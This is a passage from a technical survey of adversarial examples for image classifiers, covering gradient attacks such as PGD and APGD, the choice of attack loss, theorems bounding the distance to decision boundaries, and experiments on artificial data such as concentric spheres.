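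Doldo and colleagues often found such cycles in real networks when an attack failed. Each PGD step depends only on the current point, so once PGD returns to a point it has visited, it repeats the same steps. Stopping at the first repeated point gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 iterations. This saved between 90% and 96% of the iterations on seven of the twelve networks, but less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, because few of their runs had entered a cycle by the end.

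### The loss surface inside the box

A gradient method can stop at a poor local maximum, and the loss of a deep network may have many such maxima inside the box. Earlier researchers had considered the inner maximisation intractable and settled for a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious the problem is in practice. They ran PGD from 20 random points around the same image, and the loss rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, both for naturally trained networks and for networks trained on PGD examples, although the latter had much lower losses.

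The runs ended at different points. The distances between these endpoints were close to those expected between random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two endpoints, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the linear approximation would predict a lower loss there than at the original image.

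Mądry and colleagues concluded that the box contains many separate maxima of nearly equal height, so it hardly matters which one PGD finds. They defined a first-order attack as one that relies only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and conjectured that no such attack will find significantly higher maxima than PGD. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. The 100,000 runs also all used the same loss and the same kind of step, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a different algorithm would find.

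Their support for the conjecture also included tests on networks trained against PGD. These are the white-box results:

| Data and budget | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | None | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| | PGD on a different loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
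| | PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 shows that FGSM missed a boundary within the budget for at least 10.3% of the test images. On MNIST, 20 restarts found adversarial examples for another 2.5% of the digits after 100-step runs had failed. Different runs may end with similar losses, but a small difference can decide whether a digit crosses the boundary. Restarts helped much less on the seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks on which Doldo and colleagues tried them. They lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points when attacks with and without restarts had the same limit of 500 iterations per image.

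### Automatic step sizes

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those steps gave no better final result. Running PGD for a thousand iterations instead of a hundred therefore does not necessarily make the attack much stronger. With their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), the user sets only the number of iterations.

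APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box. At each iteration it computes an ordinary projected step to a point z and then moves to

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + 0.75(z − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_{t−1}))

The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move and damps sudden reversals. The algorithm may halve the step size at certain checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then, which is a sign of a cycle. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. This schedule lets the search explore the box with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones.

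Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes, on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of them. The gain was small on average, with a robust accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best. APGD is still in standard use as part of AutoAttack, for example in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

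Doldo and colleagues dispute APGD's advantage and report that PGD with fixed steps often beats it, but their APGD figures are hard to accept. For one CIFAR-10 network they measured a robust accuracy of 69.35% under APGD, whereas Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with the same loss and a fifth as many iterations. A fault in the code or its settings is more likely to explain the gap than a weakness in the algorithm. Such faults are common. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that implementation problems prevented many of them from finding better solutions or running at all.

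### The choice of loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the prediction is wrong whenever another class has a higher probability. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is correct. A loss above log 10 (about 2.30) means the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class must have a higher probability. Between these values, the loss does not determine whether the prediction is correct.

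PGD can raise the loss by spreading probability over several wrong classes without putting any of them ahead of the correct class. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give a real example with two perturbed versions of the same image. In one, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the most likely wrong class 20.24%, so the attack has failed with a loss of 1.196. In the other, the correct class has 34.74% and the wrong class 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded, although the loss is lower, at 1.057. Liu and colleagues estimate that this spreading of probability causes PGD to miss 1.5% to 3% of images that another attack can make the model misclassify.

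Several alternative losses directly compare the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. The CW loss, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, which is the negative of the logit margin. It is positive exactly when the image is misclassified. This is the alternative loss that made no improvement in the CIFAR-10 results above. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the same quantity by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss. Over their 43 networks, switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%, a much larger effect than switching from PGD to APGD. Part of this drop comes from networks whose cross-entropy gradients had almost vanished.

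The loss also matters more than the step size on networks without such obvious defects. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, attacked 29 of the highest-ranked networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They used the difference between the two probabilities as the loss, in place of the difference between the two logits. The results for the top CIFAR-10 network were:

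| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 73.98% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 73.84% |
| PGD, DLR | 72.03% |
| PGD, probability difference | 71.76% |
| AutoAttack | 71.10% |

Adapting the step size gained 0.14 points, while changing the loss gained 2.22. On eleven ImageNet networks, using the probability difference as the loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.22 points compared with the best older loss. Xie and colleagues also built a two-stage attack around this loss. The first stage either raises the rival class's probability or lowers the correct class's, and the second maximises the difference between them. On the top CIFAR-10 network, this attack matched AutoAttack's result of 71.10% robust accuracy in about 3% of the running time.

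Liu and colleagues' sequential difference maximization (SDM) attack also works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then suppresses the other leading classes in turn so that their probability shifts to the strongest incorrect class. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images, compared with 57.28% for APGD and 56.55% for PGD. It beat both in most other tests, but not with the largest budgets. At ε = 16/255 on the same network, APGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%.

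### The conjecture since 2017

All of these attacks except AutoAttack's gradient-free component use only first-order information, so PGD with cross-entropy is not the strongest first-order attack. Read narrowly, the conjecture is about how high the maxima are, not how many images are misclassified, so SDM's successes at a lower loss do not contradict it. APGD finds higher values of the same cross-entropy loss, but this usually lowers robust accuracy only slightly. The broader claim, that a network that withstands PGD will withstand every first-order attack, is false for some defences. Croce and Hein tested several networks on which APGD with a targeted version of DLR gave a robust accuracy more than 30 points lower than APGD with cross-entropy.

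For networks trained as Mądry and colleagues proposed, the claim was close to correct. Their public CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 44.75%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%. On their MNIST network, the most effective single attack in AutoAttack was Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen square regions and uses no gradients. It reduced robust accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for APGD with either loss. So for at least 2% of the digits, the boundary was within 0.3, and Square Attack found it when 100 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy did not.

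## What has been proved about boundary distance

A successful attack puts an upper limit on one image's distance from one network's decision boundary. A theorem can cover every classifier for a given kind of data, or every network of a given design, but its assumptions may not hold for real images and trained networks.

### The isoperimetric argument

Suppose that all inputs of one class are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that a classifier gets a small share μ of them wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

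Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

whatever the classifier. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.99), for example, is 2.33, because 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.33.

The proof starts from an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shapes have the least surface for their size. On a sphere, it implies that for errors of a given total size, the average distance from other points to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Scattered errors are closer to most points. An upper bound on the average distance for the cap therefore holds for every error set of the same size.

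The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Most points are very close to the equator, so this height is also roughly their distance from the cap.

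When n = 500 and the error rate is 1%, the average point is within about 0.10 of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million increases this distance to only about 0.21. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Only 1% of points lie more than 0.10 below the equator, so the other 99% are within about 0.21 of the 1% cap.

The effect depends on high dimension. On a circle, where n = 2, errors that cover 1% of the circle can form a single arc of 3.6 degrees, and the average point is then about a quarter of the way round the circle from that arc.

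Because all the points have the same true class, the classifier must assign different classes to a misclassified point and a correctly classified one. The line between them therefore crosses a decision boundary, so the bound also applies to the distance to the boundary. The bound does not show how an attacker would find the error. Gilmer and colleagues also compared the bound with the errors of networks trained to tell two concentric spheres apart.

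### Classifiers without errors

A classifier that makes no mistakes on its data can still have a decision boundary close to most of the data points if the classes are spread widely enough. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved this for spheres and cubes.

On the sphere, take any class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the surface. The points it assigns to other classes then cover at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of that other half, measured along the surface, make up at least

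1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. With n = 500 and ε = 0.2, this is 99.997%. Only the remaining 0.003% of the sphere is safe, in the sense that the classifier assigns it to the class and no boundary is within ε.

The guarantee can fail for a class only if many of its examples fall in this small region. If the class's density is nowhere more than V times that of an even spread, at most V × 0.003% of its examples can be there. With V = 10, at least 99.97% of the examples are either misclassified or within 0.2 of the boundary. The bound guarantees nothing once V exceeds about 34,000. V can easily get that large in 500 dimensions, because a cap that starts only 0.18 above the equator covers less than 1/34,000 of the sphere.

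Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube. For the ℓ2 norm, Shafahi and colleagues prove that the share of examples that are misclassified or within ε of the boundary is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, although the cube's diagonal grows as √n. With ε = 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem gives some guarantee for any U below about two billion.

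But densities grow very quickly with dimension. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube, with each of the 3,072 values confined to 99% of its range, U is 1/0.99³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. The class could still be vulnerable, because if all the classes shared the smaller cube, the theorem would apply to that cube instead. The theorem can establish little about real images unless their distribution is known.

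The result is weakest for ℓ∞, the norm that FGSM and PGD use most. The same formula holds, but with ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number for every possible U. Shafahi and colleagues note that the proof could hardly be improved, since some sets in the cube grow almost as slowly as the formula allows. For example, if a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, only about 6% of the cube lies within 8/255 of its boundary in ℓ∞, however many other pixels the image has.

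### Beyond spheres and cubes

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any data with concentration of measure, which means that every set containing at least half of the data is close to nearly all of the rest. Let α(b) be the largest share of the data that can be farther than b from such a set. They proved that if a classifier's error rate μ is greater than α(b), more than half of the data are within b of an error.

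The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the data are farther than b from every error. Because this set contains at least half of the data, all but a share α(b) of the data must be within b of it. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one of them is within b of this set, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the data are therefore within b of an error. The same property applies to these points, so all but a share α(b′) of the data are within b + b′ of an error.

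The theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues covers spheres, normal distributions, cubes and data with n independent features, where distance is the number of features changed. For independent features, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worse than those from exact isoperimetric inequalities. Like the sphere theorem, theirs shows only that nearby errors exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks that find them when the features are independent.

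In this theorem, an error is a point whose true class differs from the classifier's answer there. If an input and a nearby error have different true classes, the classifier may give the same answer at both, and there may be no decision boundary between them. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore also derive bounds for the case where the classifier's answer must change.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, study data that more closely resemble photographs. They assume that a generator turns a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image g(z), as many image-generating networks do, and that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, smoothness means that moving z by a distance s moves the image by at most Ks, for some constant K.

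The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions then shows that a short move in z reaches another class, and smoothness keeps the resulting change in the image small. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images with a boundary within η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2K²))

For η = 2K this is 83%. Whether 2K is a small change depends on d. If K is 1 and the images are scaled to a typical length of √d, then 2K is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

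These adversarial examples are images that the generator could produce. A classifier could do much worse on changes that leave the generator's range, but it can avoid this by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the original is r away from the altered input, so the replacement is at most r from the altered input and at most 2r from the original. The boundary distance for arbitrary changes is then at least half of what it is for changes within the generator's range.

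The 2018 paper also has a theorem about transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, then the fraction for which the same change of size η alters both answers is at least the bound above minus 2δ. With η = 2K and 1% disagreement, this lower bound is 81%.

### The reply from real images

The bound for generated images holds for any classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people resist all small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many independent inputs. Their theorem would still be correct, but it would not apply to photographs.

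The sphere theorem has a similar gap. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the error rate alone forces the boundary to be close to typical digits on MNIST. They constructed a set of errors consisting of all inputs on one side of a hyperplane perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. This set contains 1% of the digits, but the average digit is 6.59 away from it in ℓ2. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest error was on average 1.3 away. So a theorem that uses only the MNIST error rate cannot explain why the network's errors were so close.

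A cut in a direction with little variation has the opposite effect. One such set contained only 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away. MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. On a sphere every direction has the same variation, so no choice of direction can put an error set farther away.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated, meaning that most of the probability lies in a very small part of the input space. Mahloujifar and colleagues use "concentration" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that every large set is close to most of the remaining points. The theorem excludes trivial cases, such as a classifier that always answers "dog" when 95% of the images are dogs.

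Confining each class to a small region does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the regions can almost touch. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that a robust classifier does exist if the regions are also well separated, but that checking this condition for natural images is generally intractable. The isoperimetric theorems therefore do not settle whether adversarial examples are unavoidable for photographs.

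### Random noise and curvature

Given the distance to the boundary, other theorems show how much larger a less carefully chosen change must be to reach it. For a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs, random noise must be about √d times larger, because a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/√d towards the boundary.

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues extended this result to an attacker who can use any combination of m randomly chosen directions in a d-dimensional input space. The gradient's projection onto these directions typically has √(m/d) of the gradient's full length, so the attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the boundary distance. If m is 1% of d, the change is only ten times the boundary distance, so a small amount of control over the direction removes most of the protection seen with random noise.

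For a curved boundary, the theorem requires a limit on the curvature. At each point of the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on that side. They define the curvature as one divided by the smallest radius among all these balls.

A short calculation shows how flat the boundary has to be. If r is the boundary distance, noise of length √d · r moves the image almost entirely sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat surface by about s²/(2R), which is d · r²/(2R) here. To keep this below a tenth of r, R must be at least 5d · r, which is about 15,000r for a CIFAR-10 image. The formal condition has the same form but is stricter, because it includes a factor that allows for unlucky random directions. If the boundary curves away from the image more than this, the noise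 may have to be much larger or may never reach it, while less noise is enough when the boundary curves around the image.

The condition is easier to meet when the attacker can move in more directions, because the required change is shorter. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image networks, with 1,000 images each. When they restricted the attacker to 1% of the dimensions, the required change averaged 10.4 to 11.0 times the unrestricted one, close to the predicted 10. They took this as evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat around the images. But the theorem does not prove that such a ratio implies flatness, because a boundary with sharp bends could give the same average.

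### Input dimension

Shafahi and colleagues also cite Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), who showed that the Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights, its steepest possible slope, becomes large in high dimensions, as when images have many pixels.

A single random linear function illustrates the effect. For its output to be near 1 on pixel values of ordinary size, its d weights must each have a magnitude of about 1/√d. Their absolute values then sum to about 0.8√d, which is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. By the distance formula for linear classifiers, an input with a score of 1 is 1/44, or about 6/255, from the boundary in ℓ∞. With four times as many pixels, this distance would be half as large.

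Large images need not be harder to classify robustly than small ones. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarged MNIST digits in which a b × b block of identical pixels replaces each original pixel. They prove that the best achievable ℓ2 boundary distance grows by exactly the factor b, as does the ℓ2 norm of the images. It grows by at most b because any attack on a small digit can be copied into the blocks, which multiplies the attack's ℓ2 norm by b. It grows by at least b because a classifier for large digits can average each block and then use the best classifier for small ones. Under ℓ∞, the best distance stays the same.

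Their experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce these classifiers. Naturally trained networks were far more vulnerable on enlarged digits than on the originals. After adversarial training, the budget the networks could withstand roughly doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable with either kind of training, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely. But the two tasks also differ in difficulty, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

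### Lower bounds from the steepest slope

The theorems so far give upper limits on the boundary distance. A lower limit comes from bounding how fast the scores can change. Suppose that K is a Lipschitz constant for F, the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's. Then a change δ lowers F by at most K‖δ‖:

F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − K‖δ‖

F stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than F(x)/K. If the same K holds for every rival, the boundary distance is at least the logit margin divided by K. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits this link between margin and robustness to Tsuzuku and colleagues. This bound resembles the first-order estimate F/‖∇F‖ but uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at x, so it is smaller and, unlike the estimate, guaranteed to hold.

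The curved example used above to explain PGD, F(u, v) = 0.6 − u − 0.1v + 0.8v², illustrates both lower and upper limits on boundary distance. Over the whole box of radius 1, the absolute slopes add up to at most 2.7, so the ℓ∞ boundary distance is at least 0.6/2.7, or 0.22. A smaller box gives a higher lower limit because the slopes vary less within it. Within a distance r, they add up to at most 1.1 + 1.6r, so F cannot reach zero until r(1.1 + 1.6r) = 0.6, which happens at r = 0.36. PGD's first misclassified point was 0.75 away, so the boundary distance is between 0.36 and 0.75. Its true value is 0.597.

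For deep networks the gap between the two limits is usually much wider. Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs gives a simple upper bound on K. If each of ten layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 3, the bound is 59,049, and a logit margin of 10 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of only 0.00017. The true slope is normally far smaller, because no single change gets the maximum stretch from every layer. Zhang and colleagues call such bounds vacuous for standard networks. Designers can build networks with a small known K, but these lose accuracy on unaltered images.

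Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality to detect attacks. An adversarial example made with budget ε is at most ε past the boundary, where the margin is zero, so its margin is at most Kε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of Kε or less therefore catches every such example. For ordinary networks they estimate K locally, and the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every tested adversarial example within the ℓ2 budget, and the formal guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them.

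With a budget of 0.5, one detector also wrongly rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, so it could rarely distinguish an ordinary image from one that an attacker had just pushed across the boundary. Training the network on PGD examples reduced the false alarm rate to 32.2%.

### Networks with random weights

Some theorems explain why a single gradient step can be enough to cross the decision boundary of a ReLU network with random weights, as it is before training. If the network has no bias terms, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so F(x) = ∇F(x) · x. With random weights, the gradient is not particularly aligned with x, so |F(x)| is typically about ‖∇F(x)‖₂‖x‖₂/√d, where d is the number of input values. The first-order estimate of the ℓ2 boundary distance, |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖₂, is then about ‖x‖₂/√d. For d = 3,072, this is 1.8% of the input's ℓ2 norm.

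One step of about that size will cross the boundary if the gradient hardly changes along the way. A nearly constant gradient is plausible because so short a step changes the input to most ReLUs only slightly, so few of them switch on or off, but this is difficult to prove for deep networks.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) describes how researchers extended the result. Daniely and Shacham proved that gradient descent with small enough steps finds adversarial examples in random networks of fixed depth, provided each layer is narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues, following work by Bubeck and colleagues, proved that one gradient step is enough, and required only that no layer be exponentially wider than another. Montanari and Wu later removed the condition on width.

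Daniely's own theorem covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. The proof reuses the isoperimetric argument, with rotations in place of points on a sphere. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and for random weights every rotation is equally likely. If reversing the sign of the input also reverses the sign of the output, as it does for some activation functions, then half of all rotations of the input give a positive output and half give a negative one. Nearly every rotation is close to rotations of both kinds, so a small rotation of the input is almost always enough to change the output's sign. The later layers can have any weights, as long as they are independent of the first layer's.

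The constants in this theorem are large. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, it guarantees an adversarial example with 90% probability only within a distance of about 18% of the input's length, ten times the simple estimate. For convolutional networks, the relevant dimension is the number of channels at each position. A colour photograph has three, far too few for the theorem to be useful. Daniely's proof, unlike the earlier ones, provides no algorithm for finding the change.

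More importantly, training changes the weights, and these theorems don't rule out that it moves the boundary farther away. They show only that a network can start out with its boundary close to nearly every input and within reach of one gradient step.

### The solutions that training prefers

Many different networks can classify the same training points correctly, and gradient descent favours some of them over others. Smorodinsky and colleagues summarise the main result, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, for two-class ReLU networks and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach a stationary point of this problem:

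minimise the sum of squared weights, with a logit margin of at least 1 on every training point

For a linear classifier, minimising the size of the weights while keeping every training point's output margin above a fixed value maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, because smaller weights make the output change more slowly as the input moves. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training points.

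A constructed example shows how. Take 1,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, all at right angles to each other and with a length of √3072, or about 55. Give each a label y_i of +1 or −1. Two networks both output exactly y_i at every point x_i:

- f(x) = Σ y_i · ReLU(2x_i · x/3072 − 1) has one unit for each training point, which responds only to inputs near it.
- f(x) = Σ y_i x_i · x/3072 is a linear function, which two ReLU units can represent.

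| Network | Smallest sum of squared weights | ℓ2 boundary distance of the training points |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per point | About 2,000 | At least 27.7 |
| Linear function | About 2.3 | 1.75 |

In the first network, a change shorter than 27.7 can't switch off a point's own unit or switch on another. In the second, an attacker can combine small movements along all 1,000 training points, and their effects add up, which is also why FGSM works on linear classifiers. A preference for small weights favours the second network, although its boundary is almost 16 times closer.

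Vardi and colleagues proved that in some settings, two-layer ReLU networks converge during training to solutions with a decision boundary close to the training points, even though much more robust networks exist for the same points. Frei and colleagues (2023) and Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved related results.

Melamed and colleagues studied networks whose training points lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The gradient for the first layer's weights is always a combination of training points, so training never changes the part of those weights perpendicular to the subspace. The random slopes from before training remain in these directions, and an attacker can use them.

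These results depend on the data and the type of unit. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a theorem by Min and Vidal (2025) with the opposite outcome, in which gradient descent with infinitely small steps finds a robust two-layer network when the data is clustered and the units use a modified ReLU that raises its output to a power.

Training may take too long to reach the most robust solution even when it is heading there, as in the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues. If the bias terms start at zero, as is common, the boundary starts in the most robust position. Any imbalance between the two neurons' initial weights then pushes it away during the first steps, and Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that it returns only at a logarithmic rate.

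The final delay depends on the size of this imbalance. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, of which 2,368 learned to classify both points. They calculate that in about 10% of such runs, the difference between the two weights must reach at least 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position. Since this difference grows logarithmically with the number of steps, that would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, because those networks can contain the same pair of neurons, but the proof does not cover them.

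## Experiments on artificial data with a known boundary

The ideal decision boundary between photographs of cats and dogs is unknown, so no one can say how much closer to the photographs a network's boundary is than it needs to be. With artificial data, researchers choose the rule that separates the classes, so they can derive the best possible boundary from geometry and measure how far a network's boundary departs from it.

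### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The ideal ℓ2 boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, which lies 0.15 from both classes and separates them without error.

The main network in "Adversarial Spheres" had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained on 50 million random points. It then classified 20 million new points without error. To look for rarer errors, the paper used a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each gradient step. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true class cannot change. Each search took up to 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and stopped at the first error.

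The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, much less than the 1.25 between the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere. No errors were found among ten million inner points, which is compatible with an error rate of at most about three in ten million. At that rate, the isoperimetric bound allows an average distance of up to 0.22, slightly more than the distance found.

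Two-dimensional slices through the space show why random testing missed these errors. On a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle. When one direction came from the attack, the boundary was badly distorted, and the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 from the centre to the inner sphere. When both directions came from the attack, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere.

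Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error that PGD found was close to the theoretical maximum, even though the largest design had 29 million parameters and the simplest was far smaller. But in tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, PGD no longer found errors late in training.

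The simplest design, the quadratic network, shows what goes wrong. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a rotation of the axes its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. The sum is α_i for the inner point on axis i and 1.69α_i for the outer point on the same axis, so the network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient is between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1.

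When the network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range. When it was trained on one million, most were outside it, but the network made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues report 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ in one place, and 394 wrong coefficients and a rate of about 10⁻¹¹ in another.

A network can be this accurate even if every coefficient is wrong. Suppose half of them are 1.2 and the other half 0.4. About half of a random point's squared length lies along each group of axes, so the sum is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network misclassifies fewer than one random point in a trillion. An attacker can bring the sum for an inner point to 1 by raising the share of its squared length along the axes with a coefficient of 1.2 from 50% to 75%. This typically requires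 moving the point a distance of only 0.26.

Longer training does not necessarily correct the coefficients. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in the right range. Further training lowered the average loss but pushed some coefficients out of the range, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Cross-entropy loss can fall when the network becomes more confident on typical points, even if it also starts to misclassify very rare ones.

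### Boundary tilting

The errors on the spheres occur on the data themselves. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) study the part of the boundary that extends beyond the data.

Suppose that the two classes lie at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = +1, and that x₂ is 0 for every example. The ideal boundary is the line x₁ = 0, at a distance of 1 from both classes. Now tilt the boundary by 85°, so that the classifier's score is

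F = x₁ cos 85° + x₂ sin 85°

F still has the correct sign for every example, so accuracy remains perfect, but the distance to the boundary is now only cos 85°, or 0.087. The shortest move to the boundary takes the point (1, 0) to about (0.992, −0.087), almost entirely along x₂, which carries no information about the class. FGSM succeeds with any ε above about 0.08. The tilt cannot be detected from test examples, because they do not vary along x₂ either.

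Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly if the data vary little along the second axis. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of the data.

Their measure of adversarial strength compares a linear classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer. Let i and j be the means of the two classes, and let m be the mirror image of i on the other side of the boundary. The strength is

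arctan(‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖)

The strength is zero when m coincides with j and approaches 90° as the boundary approaches i. If the boundary passes midway between the means, the strength equals the angle between the weight vectors of the two classifiers, which is 85° in the example. Some deviation from the nearest centroid classifier can improve accuracy. But for any classifier tilted further than the most accurate linear classifier, a less tilted one is at least as accurate.

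### The dispute over linearity

The first of Tanay and Griffin's three objections to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues is that, as the number of pixels grows, a classifier's scores grow as fast as the effect of perturbations on them. To support this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the SVM on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side length, and the perturbation was no less visible on the larger digits.

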